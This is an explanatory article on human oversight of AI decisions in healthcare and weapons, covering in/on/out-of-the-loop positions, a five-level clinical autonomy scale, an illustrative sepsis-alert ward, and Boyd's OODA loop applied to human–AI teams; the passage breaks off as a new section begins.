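# Human oversight of AI decisions in healthcare and other safety-critical settings, and the OODA loop

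## What does it mean for a human to be in, on or out of the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person reviews what an AI system proposes or does and can overrule it. It is the usual safeguard where a machine's mistake could hurt someone. For example, a radiologist confirms what software has marked on a scan, a weapons operator authorises a strike, and a programmer approves a change written by a coding tool. In hospitals, the AI system is usually clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician an alert, risk score, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. Some of this software now runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and respond in text, such as the model behind ChatGPT.

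People who write about oversight describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop", the repeated cycle of taking in information, choosing and acting. A well-known model of this cycle is the American military strategist John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

A human's position in, on or out of the loop matters most when a decision is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong choice can injure or kill someone. Some decisions are more safety-critical than others. Pan, Liu and Liu, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose that hospitals grade AI-supported recommendations partly by how severe the harm from a wrong recommendation would be, whether it could be reversed, and how little time there is to act. For chemotherapy dosing or a decision to withhold urgent care, they would let the AI supply only information and options. For drafting a clinical note, they ask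 only that the clinician check the text for errors and omissions before signing.

### Three positions

*AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page guide from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), defines the three positions for hospitals. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts with no human review of the individual case. DiNapoli (2026) shows in *The End of the Loop* that military writers use the terms in much the same way, though he considers this picture simplified.

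A doctor is in the loop when software drafts an antibiotic order but the order doesn't reach the pharmacy until she signs it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes AI agents (systems that plan steps and operate other software) that prepare orders, messages and referrals, which a human must approve before they are sent. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined the military equivalent as a robot that can select targets but can use force only on a human command.

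A person on the loop watches the system instead of approving each action. For example, an infusion pump's software might raise and lower the drug rate by itself while a nurse follows the monitor and can stop it. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 8,532 registered studies, has a separate category for systems that change an infusion rate, a ventilator setting or a stimulation amplitude without a person authorising each adjustment. Software companies are making a similar change. GitLab's *Earn autonomy with evidence* describes coding agents that work within set limits while people step in on exceptions.

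If the same kind of software adjusted a nerve stimulator in a patient's home and nobody followed the readings, the human would be out of the loop. Utah's prescription pilot is a step in that direction. In it, the company Doctronic takes responsibility for what Penultimate's *who is responsible when the software acts* calls "a bounded clinical act". Outside medicine, the usual example is the sentry gun, which selects and fires on moving objects in an area once a commander has switched it on. The commander can also switch it off, but that protects people only if somebody can see the mistake and reach the switch in time. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, argues that the off switch doesn't put the commander back on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets on its own, but he treats the difference as one of degree.

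Much of the confusion about these terms comes from not saying which decision they refer to. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and calculates its own path to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance. Similarly, with the infusion pump, a doctor who prescribes the drug is in the loop for starting it, and the nurse is on the loop for each change of rate.

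A human can be "out of the loop" and still have authority over the system. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which Chen applies to healthcare in *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, list "human in command" alongside in and on the loop. This is an organisation's power to decide whether to use a system at all, and under what limits. A hospital board can hold that power over software even if nobody reviews the software's individual decisions.

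### Five levels of clinical autonomy

The three positions are too coarse for current hospital software because they do not separate a program that suggests an antibiotic from one that has already filled in the order. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) proposes a scale of five levels, A0 to A4. The right-hand column below applies the scale to hypothetical software for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

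| Level | What the AI may do | Who releases the action | Sepsis software at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Present information | The clinician | Shows temperature, heart rate and blood results on one screen |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommend or warn | The clinician, who writes the order | Warns of possible sepsis and suggests antibiotics |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that is ready to run | The clinician, who approves it for this patient | Fills in the antibiotic order and holds it for a signature |
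| A3: bounded delegated action | Act within set limits | The AI | Orders a blood test whenever the risk score passes a threshold |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt it over time | The AI | Starts treatment and changes it as results arrive |

The step from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, is one of the two that matter most on this scale. Below this boundary, a wrong suggestion has no effect until a clinician writes the order herself, which gives her a chance to think about it. Above it, the order already exists and she only has to release it, so Liu and Liu require her authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A click made out of habit would not meet this requirement, even though the software would accept it.

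The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it, a human no longer approves each case, and an error reaches the patient unless somebody notices it afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the line in the same place, between drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously. In the older vocabulary, the human is in the loop at A2. At A3 and A4, the human is on the loop if someone is monitoring and out of the loop if nobody is.

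Other scales exist, but the same number often means different things on different scales. Aviation has defined levels of automation, whereas medicine has no standard ones, as *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) notes. For example, Level 3 means an agent that needs a clinician's sign-off in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, supervised autonomy in PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), and fully autonomous operation in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026). *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the move from advice to delegated execution at Level 3 and treats it as the critical transition. Delegation also begins at number 3 on the Liu scale.

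According to PHTI, most products on the market were still assistive or semi-autonomous in early 2026. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* found no system that runs an entire clinical workflow by itself. PHTI holds that AI will deliver its full value only at the higher levels of autonomy, while Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

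### Why the scale classifies actions and not products

Liu and Liu assign a level to each "task-action pair" within its deployment workflow. The task might be "detect sepsis", the action "order a blood test", and the workflow the way a particular ward has set up the software. They don't assign a level to a whole product, because one product usually does several things with different permissions. The same sepsis program could display results (A0), warn a nurse (A1) and hold an antibiotic order for signature (A2), all for the same patient.

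The level can also change with the set-up while the software stays the same. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of inbox tools that sort and draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. A hospital crosses the delegation boundary when it switches on automatic sending. Permissions can also differ between patients. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* for AI that acts alone on some cases and only supports the clinician on others.

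*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* similarly recommends setting autonomy separately for each class of action. For example, an agent may read mailboxes by itself but need a person's approval for each message it deletes. In kidney medicine, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends thresholds for which actions an agent may run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association's October 2026 framework also bases what an AI may do, and under what oversight, on the function it performs.

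Two tools can be equally autonomous but have very different consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* contrasts an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent that goes to a trial participant. Pan, Liu and Liu's earlier scheme includes risk in the classification. It splits a workflow into tasks, assigns each a tier, and moves a task to a stricter tier when, for instance, the patient becomes unstable or the input data are incomplete.

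The A0–A4 scale is also untested. Liu and Liu present it as a viewpoint, illustrate it with documented systems and invented scenarios, and leave it to independent evaluators to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same action. The scale is useful for specifying exactly what a hospital has delegated, but it is not evidence that any level is safe.

### A ward with a sepsis alert

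Take a ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Software at level A1 checks every patient and raises an alert when it detects likely sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 90%. All these numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real product.

| | Septic | Not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
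| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software flags 80% of the 50 patients with sepsis, giving 40 true alerts and 10 missed cases. It also flags 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, giving 95 false alerts. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are right, which surprises many people who have just read "90% specificity". The share is low because patients without sepsis outnumber septic patients 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more alerts than an 80% detection rate among septic patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same software would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and about 7% of its alerts would be right.

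The ward also gives a concrete meaning to the terms that researchers use for what goes wrong between a person and a machine:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, as when a doctor trusts an alert although the patient in front of her looks well and has normal blood results.
- A **commission error** is following machine advice that is wrong: she treats one of the 95 patients with a false alert for sepsis.
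- An **omission error** is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it: she passes over one of the 10 septic patients because no alert appeared.
- **Complacency** is monitoring a machine less closely than its real error rate warrants, as when staff stop checking the 865 patients without alerts although the software misses one septic patient in five.
- An **override** is a human decision to reject or change what the AI proposed, such as dismissing an alert or altering the treatment that came with it.

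A perfect reviewer on this ward would dismiss 95 of the 135 alerts, about 70%, so a high override rate does not by itself show that staff are ignoring good advice. But dismissing one of the 40 true alerts could kill a patient. Sometimes the alert is correct but the proposed treatment is not, and the right override is to keep the diagnosis and change the order. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) mentions sepsis protocols in patients with renal failure, where a recommendation may omit important context.

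The table also shows that requiring a doctor's approval does not protect the patients the software misses. Suppose the hospital moves the software to A2, so that each alert arrives with an antibiotic order to sign. The doctor now has 135 orders to review and can stop any of the 95 wrong ones. But the software produces no order for the 10 patients it misses, so she has nothing to approve or reject for them. Staff will find these patients only if they keep checking people the software has not flagged.

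### Two claims about the reviewer

The usual case for keeping a person in the loop rests on two claims. The first is that a human reviewer catches the machine's errors. On the ward, this would mean that the doctor dismisses most of the 95 false alerts, still acts on the 40 true ones, and finds at least some of the 10 patients the machine missed.

In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that AI with human review gives better diagnoses and fewer medical errors than either automated AI or traditional care. However, their narrative review has no pooled figures and no standard procedure for extracting data, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many errors a reviewer would catch. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls it an assumption that a human can step in when an automated system fails,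 and the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), considers many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic. The myths it lists, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), include the beliefs that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations and that automation leaves human judgment unaffected.

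Even supporters of human review attach conditions to it. AMIA calls a human in the loop essential but warns that a human "check" is not enough. Chen expects little protection from a clinician who is overloaded, under-informed or too deferential to the system. GitLab considers a checkpoint that nobody exercises worse than none, because it creates confidence without scrutiny. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that, under European data protection law, a person who routinely applies a system's outputs without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

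The other claim is that removing the reviewer is dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and would undermine other safeguards for civilians. A prominent opponent of the claim in medicine is Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who expects autonomous AI to outperform clinicians at diagnosis and treatment recommendations. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), he argues that human oversight may make results worse as the models become more accurate. This would happen, for example, if a doctor did more harm by dismissing true alerts than she prevented by dismissing false ones.

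The two claims are partly independent. If the doctor signs all 135 orders unread, removing her does not change which patients receive antibiotics, though it may change who is responsible for the result. If she stops 80 of the 95 wrong orders and none of the 40 right ones, then without her 80 more patients would receive antibiotics they do not need.

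## What is Boyd's OODA loop?

The OODA loop describes how a person or an organisation copes with a changing situation. They observe it, orient (make sense of the observations), decide what to do, act, and then observe again. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, began by asking why some pilots win dogfights and went on to develop a general account of conflict.

The loop is useful in medicine because it separates mistakes that have the same result. For example, a patient with sepsis may go untreated because the doctor never saw the blood results (a failure to observe), saw them but attributed them to something else (orient), recognised sepsis but chose the wrong drug (decide), or ordered the right drug but nobody gave it (act).

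### From air combat to a theory of conflict

Boyd taught air combat at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where he had a standing bet of $40 that he could outmanoeuvre any pilot within 40 seconds. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), writes that Boyd never lost the bet. Boyd later helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters.

In *Coming Full Circle with Boyd's OODA Loop Ideas*, Angerman (2004) traces the loop to 1974, when Boyd investigated why American F-86 pilots had done so well in the Korean War against the MiG-15, a better aircraft in most respects. According to Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, Boyd credited good training, a cockpit with a clearer view, and the F-86's ability to switch quickly between manoeuvres. The YF-16 also easily beat another new fighter in a trial because it changed manoeuvre faster, although Boyd's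 calculations of how each aircraft gained and lost energy had predicted a close contest.

Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" (1976) is about how people form and revise ideas. It never mentions the OODA loop, as a reader's comment under the blog post *Bookends* (2016) points out, but it contains the reasoning behind the orientation step. Boyd argued that people need a mental model of the world to act, that no model fits the world completely, and that refining a model from the inside eventually produces confusion. His remedy was to break several models into parts (destruction) and build a new one from the pieces (creation). A later briefing illustrates this by taking the skis from a ski slope, the outboard motor from a motorboat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the rubber treads from a toy tank, and combining them into a snowmobile.

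Boyd supported his claim about refining models with three results from mathematics and physics. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern what a formal system of arithmetic can prove, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, and the second law of thermodynamics says that disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. Boyd concluded that nobody can determine the nature of a system from within it. None of these results is about human beliefs, and some of the critics whom Brown and Osinga discuss call this use of them pseudoscience. But Boyd's practical advice does not depend on these results. For example, a doctor who checks a diagnosis only against the assumptions that produced it is unlikely to find a mistake in it.

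"Patterns of Conflict", a briefing Boyd first drafted in 1977 and revised until 1987, extended the argument from aircraft to armies. He compared campaigns ranging from ancient China to the German blitzkrieg and modern guerrilla wars, and argued that the winners often changed the situation faster than the losers could make sense of it. Brown and Osinga defend Boyd but describe his survey of history as somewhat selective and biased.

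It is unclear when the loop came to have four steps. The comment under *Bookends* quotes a 1977 interview in which Boyd lists only "observe, decide, and act", and says that he added orientation over the next few years. But according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. He first drew the loop in 1995, while preparing his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing".

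### The four steps

Suppose a doctor visits a patient two days after bowel surgery.

1. **Observe:** She takes in information. The patient has a temperature of 38.9°C, a fast pulse and falling blood pressure, and he seems confused.
2. **Orient:** She works out what the information means. She knows that bowel surgery can leak, remembers a similar patient, and concludes that he probably has sepsis.
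3. **Decide:** She chooses what to do, which is to take blood samples, start antibiotics and call the surgeon.
4. **Act:** She does it. The patient's condition changes, which gives her something new to observe.

Boyd's diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". On this view, the antibiotics both treat the patient and test the diagnosis. If the patient gets worse, the doctor should reconsider the diagnosis as well as the dose.

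### Why orientation matters most

Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. His diagram shows five elements of orientation, which the table illustrates with the same doctor.

| Ingredient | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Inherited ways of perceiving and reacting | She notices a gasping patient at once, but struggles to watch a steady monitor for hours |
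| Cultural traditions | Habits and assumptions of a society, profession or workplace | Junior doctors on her ward rarely question a surgeon's diagnosis |
| Previous experience | What has happened to her before | She missed a leak after the same operation last year |
| New information | What she has just learned | A blood test shows high lactate, a warning sign in sepsis |
| Analysis and synthesis | Taking explanations apart and combining the pieces | She stops treating the fever, confusion and low blood pressure as three problems and sees one infection |

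The ingredients affect each other. Her experience of the missed leak makes the lactate result more alarming, while the ward's deference to surgeons may stop her from acting on it. She may not notice the deference. One of Boyd's briefings includes a passage by the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who argued that people stop being aware of learned habits, which continue to control their behaviour.

Orientation also determines what people look for. If the doctor assumes that painkillers have confused the patient, she will check his drug chart and may never order the lactate test. This makes a wrong orientation hard to correct, because she doesn't collect the evidence against it. The same would apply if her assumption came from an AI system's diagnosis.

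Boyd held that each pass through the loop also shapes later orientation, so a patient the doctor nearly misdiagnoses becomes part of the experience she brings to later cases. To improve orientation, he recommended looking at a situation from several perspectives and exposing people with different skills to a variety of situations together. A nurse who has watched the patient all night and a surgeon who knows how the operation went may each recognise something the doctor would miss.

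### Acting without a separate decision

A nurse who finds a patient without a pulse starts chest compressions without comparing options, because her training has already linked the situation to the response. Boyd called this "implicit guidance and control". *The OODA Loop and Lean* explains that in his diagram it runs from orientation directly to both action and observation. The path to observation covers habits of attention, such as an experienced nurse looking at a patient's breathing before looking at the monitor.

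Boyd wanted organisations to rely on these implicit links as much as they could. People who have trained together and understand the situation in the same way need fewer instructions, which saves time and reduces misunderstandings. *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012) summarises his advice for a contest with a thinking opponent as using implicit guidance as much as possible.

But if the nurse has misread the situation, her practised response will be wrong and just as quick, with no deciding step at which she might stop. In a contest, an opponent can also learn a person's practised responses and predict them.

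Boyd's praise of implicit action suits a resuscitation team better than it suits a human overseer, whose job is to check proposals. A doctor who signs her fiftieth prepared order of the day by reflex has skipped the separate decision that Liu and Liu's approval rule depends on.

### What the popular circle leaves out

Most drawings of the OODA loop show four boxes in a circle, with one arrow from each to the next. Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd never drew this version. His own diagram runs from observation on the left to action on the right and adds several things:

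- The five ingredients interact inside orientation, which the circle shows as a single box.
- Implicit guidance and control connects orientation directly to observation and action.
- Feedback runs from both decision and action to observation. The doctor may decide on an antibiotic and then check for an allergy before she orders it.
- Outside information and unfolding circumstances enter observation whether or not she has finished the previous cycle. The patient's blood pressure can drop while she is still writing the order.

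In the fuller diagram, the steps overlap and influence each other, so a person can observe, reconsider and act at almost the same time. But Boyd was partly responsible for the simple circle. "Patterns of Conflict" refers to a "time cycle or loop", and *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* says that he was still describing a linear sequence in 1989.

### Why tempo is supposed to confuse an opponent

In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd argued that to win, we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries or, better still, get inside their OODA loop. For example, one pilot might change manoeuvre every two seconds while his opponent needs five seconds to see a manoeuvre, understand it and respond. By the time the slower pilot responds, the faster one has changed manoeuvre at least twice, so the response no longer fits the situation.

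The slower pilot then sees a result he didn't expect. He can't easily tell whether he misjudged the first manoeuvre or his opponent has since done something else, so he has trouble correcting his understanding of the fight. Boyd expected the slower pilot to overreact to some events and underreact to others until his actions no longer made sense together. The faster side wins by disrupting the slower side's orientation, so that the slower side loses track of what is happening.

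The US military adopted a simpler version. *Joint Vision 2010*, a document from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning that American forces would complete all four steps much faster than their opponents. Brown and Osinga consider this reading incomplete. Boyd also wanted actions to be varied, irregular and hard to detect, since an opponent can adapt to a fast but predictable routine. They add that quick cycles matter most in tactical fighting and much less in strategy, where large organisations have more time and more ways to recover.

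Going through the loop faster helps someone whose orientation is wrong only if they use the extra observations to question it. Suppose the doctor mistakes sepsis for heart failure and gives a drug that removes fluid from the body, which can lower the patient's blood pressure further. If she repeats the dose every hour instead of every four hours without questioning the diagnosis, she harms him sooner.

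### Criticisms and replies

Many critics find the model too vague to use. It requires a commander to orient well but gives no method for weighing experience against new information when they conflict. The British officer J. P. Storr went further and argued that OODA loops do not exist, because real armies make many decisions at once, at different levels. Brown and Osinga reply that Boyd allowed for this. "Patterns of Conflict" gives every unit its own loop, with the faster loops of small units running inside the slower loops of larger ones. This answers Storr's point about multiple decisions, but not the complaint about vagueness. Boyd's fuller diagram shows more influences on a decision than the circle does, but gives no rule for combining them.

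The model is also hard to test. Boyd left slides and one dense essay rather than a scholarly argument with refutable hypotheses, and he used historical cases whose outcomes he already knew. For example, if American pilots in the Korean War had better training and a clearer view as well as a more agile aircraft, their victories do not show how much tempo contributed. Brown and Osinga defend Boyd by arguing that he was teaching a way of thinking about conflict rather than a doctrine, and that his loop is more a model of learning than of decision-making. This defence is reasonable, but it means accepting that the loop makes few predictions. Researchers can use the loop to identify where in a decision an error arose, but they need experiments to measure how often people make that error.

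A more important objection for healthcare is that Boyd built the model for contests with an adversary, and an infection cannot reason about what a doctor will do. His supporters can reply that he applied the same reasoning to science and engineering, which don't require an opponent, in "The Conceptual Spiral" (1992). *The OODA Loop and Lean* also treats the loop as a picture of how any living system interacts with its surroundings. I think this reply works for orientation and feedback, which doctors need as much as pilots do, but not for tempo. Speed helps in Boyd's contests because it confuses the opponent, whereas quick treatment of sepsis helps because the patient is deteriorating.

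### Brehmer's dynamic OODA loop

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied military command, observed that Boyd's diagram has so many feedback paths that it is a model of stages with several loops. In 2005 he proposed a revision, the dynamic OODA loop, which combines Boyd's ideas with cybernetics, the study of how systems use feedback to control themselves. In Brehmer's version, a commander makes sense of the situation in light of a mission and issues orders. Other people carry out the orders, and the commander then has to find out what effects their actions had.

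This accounts for delays that thinking faster cannot remove. Orders take time to carry out, actions take time to have an effect, and news of the effect takes time to arrive. For example, the doctor might order an antibiotic at 10:00 and the nurse might give it at 10:40. The fever may last another day or more even if the drug is working, and the laboratory may need two days to identify the bacteria. If the doctor switches antibiotics at noon because the patient still has a fever, she has not given the first drug time to work. Checking the patient every ten minutes would make this mistake more likely.

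Her own actions also complicate what she observes. Suppose she gives the patient a second drug to raise his blood pressure, and by noon the reading is normal. He may be recovering, or the drug may be holding his blood pressure up while the infection gets worse. To tell the difference, she has to know what she has done to him and what his blood pressure would probably be without it.

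## How is the OODA loop applied when AI does part of the deciding?

When software takes over some of the steps in Boyd's loop, a clinician's chance of catching an error depends on which steps she still does herself. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient can notice mistakes in the software's advice that she couldn't detect from the advice alone.

### Dividing the loop between a person and an AI

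Many AI systems recommend a course of action and leave the choice to a person. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes how these systems divide the loop. The AI gathers information (observe), works out what it means or which options exist (orient), and may also recommend an option. The person makes the final decision and carries it out, serving mainly as a "safety checkpoint". Srivastava and her co-authors see this as a weakness because the person often doesn't know what information the AI used or how it reached its conclusion.

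*Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong, Ashelford and colleagues, 2018) splits the orienting step between a trained model and human judgement. The model works only from its input data, whereas the person may also be able to look at the situation directly. On the sepsis ward, the software has the patient's recorded temperature and blood results, while the doctor can also see that he is pale and sweating. The paper calls things outside the model's scope but within the human's knowledge "unknown knowns". A reviewer who knows such things can correct the machine even if it analyses their shared data better than she does.

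*Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a paper by Blaha for NATO's science and technology organisation, gives the machine a complete OODA loop of its own. Blaha matches each of Boyd's ingredients of orientation to a feature of a computer. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and trained algorithms and databases replace previous experience. Some of these comparisons are loose, since an operating system doesn't influence a diagnosis the way a ward's tradition of deferring to surgeons does.

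Blaha's paper describes two ways to connect the human's loop with the machine's. They can run in parallel, with the human and the machine each observing the world and sending each other messages, or they can be coupled, with the output of one becoming the input of the other. Coupling suits work in which people experience the world only through machines, such as managing satellites or defending a computer network. A doctor on the ward can walk over to the patient, so her loop can run in parallel with the software's. If the hospital moves her to a control room to review alerts from six wards, she relies on machines to observe the patients, much like a satellite operator.

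### The four stages of automation

Automation researchers had already divided decisions in a similar way without using Boyd's loop. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its four stages correspond closely to Boyd's four steps.

| Boyd's step | Stage of automation | Low automation | High automation |
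|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | A nurse takes the patient's temperature and writes it down | Sensors record his vital signs continuously |
| Orient | Information analysis | The doctor interprets the results | Software calculates his risk of sepsis |
| Decide | Decision selection | The doctor chooses an antibiotic | Software selects the drug and dose |
| Act | Action implementation | A nurse prepares and gives the drug | A pump starts the infusion |

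Each stage can have a different level of automation, as Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke explain in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* Giving the level for each stage is more precise than saying that "the AI orients". For example, software that prints abnormal blood results in red automates a little of the analysis, while software that outputs a diagnosis automates most of it.

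The stage model is less good at showing how the steps affect each other. In Boyd's diagram, orientation also guides observation. For example, a nurse who reads that a patient has a low risk of sepsis may check his temperature every eight hours instead of every four. The hospital has automated only the analysis, but it now collects less information too. Parasuraman and colleagues did recognise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill.

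Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it. Software that recommends treatment for sepsis has already done the analysis, so the doctor becomes its supervisor. The software could instead show her the evidence for and against several explanations, such as sepsis, dehydration and a reaction to a drug, without recommending any. This leaves more of the reasoning to her, although the software still selects and presents the evidence.

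### The sepsis ward, three times

In the earlier example of an invented ward of 1,000 patients, the software raises 40 true alerts and 95 false ones and misses 10 patients with sepsis. One of the false alerts concerns a man who takes steroids, which can raise the white blood cell count. A nurse measured his pulse and breathing just after he walked back from physiotherapy. His chart therefore shows a fast pulse, fast breathing and a high white blood cell count, all signs of sepsis, but he has no infection.

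One of the 10 missed patients is a woman with sepsis. She has no fever, and her heart medicine keeps her pulse slow, so her chart looks normal. Her only obvious symptom is new confusion, which nobody has recorded.

The table shows who does what under three ways of setting up the software. The levels are those of Liu and Liu's scale.

| Step | Alert only (A1) | Drafted order awaiting approval (A2) | Automatic treatment (A3) |
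|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The software reads the chart, and the doctor examines the patient | The software reads the chart, and the doctor reads its summary | The software reads the chart |
| Orient | The software estimates the risk, and the doctor makes her own diagnosis | The software proposes sepsis, and the doctor judges whether that is plausible | The software estimates the risk |
| Decide | The doctor chooses whether and how to treat | The doctor approves or rejects the order | The software applies a threshold that the hospital chose earlier |
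| Act | The doctor writes the order, and a nurse gives the drug | The software sends the approved order, and a nurse gives the drug | The software sends the order, and a nurse gives the drug |

If the software only sends an alert, the doctor goes to the man's bed. He looks comfortable and tells her about the physiotherapy. She sees the steroids on his drug chart, waits ten minutes and takes his pulse again. It has fallen, so she dismisses the alert. She has observed all she needs to for this patient, but the software chose which patient she observed, and while she is with him, she isn't with the confused woman. An error gets through if she accepts the alert without examining him, or if she relies on alerts to decide who needs examining.

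Now suppose the alert arrives with an antibiotic order for her to sign. The screen shows the man's pulse, breathing and white-cell count, and all three support the order. She doesn't see that he is comfortable or hear where he has been. She could still examine him, but examining all 135 flagged patients at 20 minutes each would take doctors 45 hours, while reading their screens at one minute each takes two and a quarter hours. The hospital saves this time largely by having doctors observe less.

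Reading the screen more carefully may not help her. Suppose 60 of the 95 false alerts come from chart data that would mislead a doctor as well as the software. She can then stop at most 35 of the wrong orders from the screen, however attentive she is. To stop any of the other 60, she needs information that isn't on the screen.

With automatic treatment, all 135 patients get a first dose, including the 95 who don't need it. The nurse who gives the drug is the last person to see the man before he receives it. She may notice that he looks well, but her task is to carry out an order, and she can prevent the error only if the hospital lets her hold the dose and call somebody. The doctor meets him after he has had the antibiotic, when his pulse is normal, and could easily conclude that the drug worked.

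This mistake can also get into the software's training data. In the loop that Preece and colleagues describe, the results of an action can be fed back into the training set. If the hospital's records count everyone treated for sepsis as having had it, all 135 alerts look correct, when only 40 were. Developers who retrain the software on these records would teach it that the man's chart is an example of sepsis.

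None of the three versions helps the woman. She depends on a nurse or doctor to talk to her, notice her confusion and start an OODA loop without an alert.

### Situation awareness, and why a late reviewer has little of it

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) cites work on anaesthesia that describes it as an ongoing process of perceiving, comprehending and projecting. For example, the doctor at the man's bedside perceives that his pulse is 118, comprehends that it is high because he has just been walking, and projects that it will fall within minutes. In Boyd's terms, perceiving is mostly part of observation, while comprehending and projecting are part of orientation.

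A doctor who joins at "decide" has a pulse reading of 118 and the software's interpretation of it. She formed no expectation about the man's pulse, so later readings are unlikely to surprise her, and surprise often prompts people to reconsider a diagnosis. Had she been at the bedside, a pulse that stayed at 118 after ten minutes of rest would have made her think again about infection.

She also has to reason in the opposite direction when she reviews an order. At the bedside she starts with the findings and asks what could have caused them, but here she starts with "sepsis" and asks whether the findings fit. Holmberg and colleagues call this backward reasoning and say it can introduce bias. The man's findings fit sepsis, but they fit steroids and exercise equally well, and nothing on the screen gives her reason to consider those. Making her record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation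 may engage her more, although she still has to make sense of the software's output afterwards.

Time pressure makes human oversight harder. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli intelligence officers said that before authorising a strike, they spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had marked. The Israeli military said its analysts examine targets independently.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see the context before the AI's advice. In two online studies, each with 90 people, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They needed no relevant experience. Everyone saw charts of the proposed flight path. Some also saw the conditions beforehand, including satellite positions and dust storms, and some of that group had to answer questions about the conditions. Each participant made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation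 and then made a final choice.

In the second study, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in certain weather conditions. Participants who had seen the conditions were less likely to agree with the AI in their final answers when it was wrong, but on average they still agreed in roughly 40% of those cases. They also reported more effort and mental demand. In the first study, where the AI was always right, participants without the context changed their answers to match the AI's, so their final agreement with it was about the same as everyone else's, around 90%. A hospital that tests its reviewers only on correct advice would therefore learn little about how well they understand the patients.

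The result supports the idea that observing first helps, but the set-up favoured that approach. The weather information pointed to exactly the conditions in which the AI failed. On a ward, nobody knows in advance which fact will reveal the AI's mistake, whether a steroid tablet, a walk or something else. The participants also had no time limit, whereas a doctor with 135 alerts has to choose which patients to examine.

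### From a loop to "predict-act"

Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks that AI is replacing the loop with something shorter. White (2026) describes three changes:

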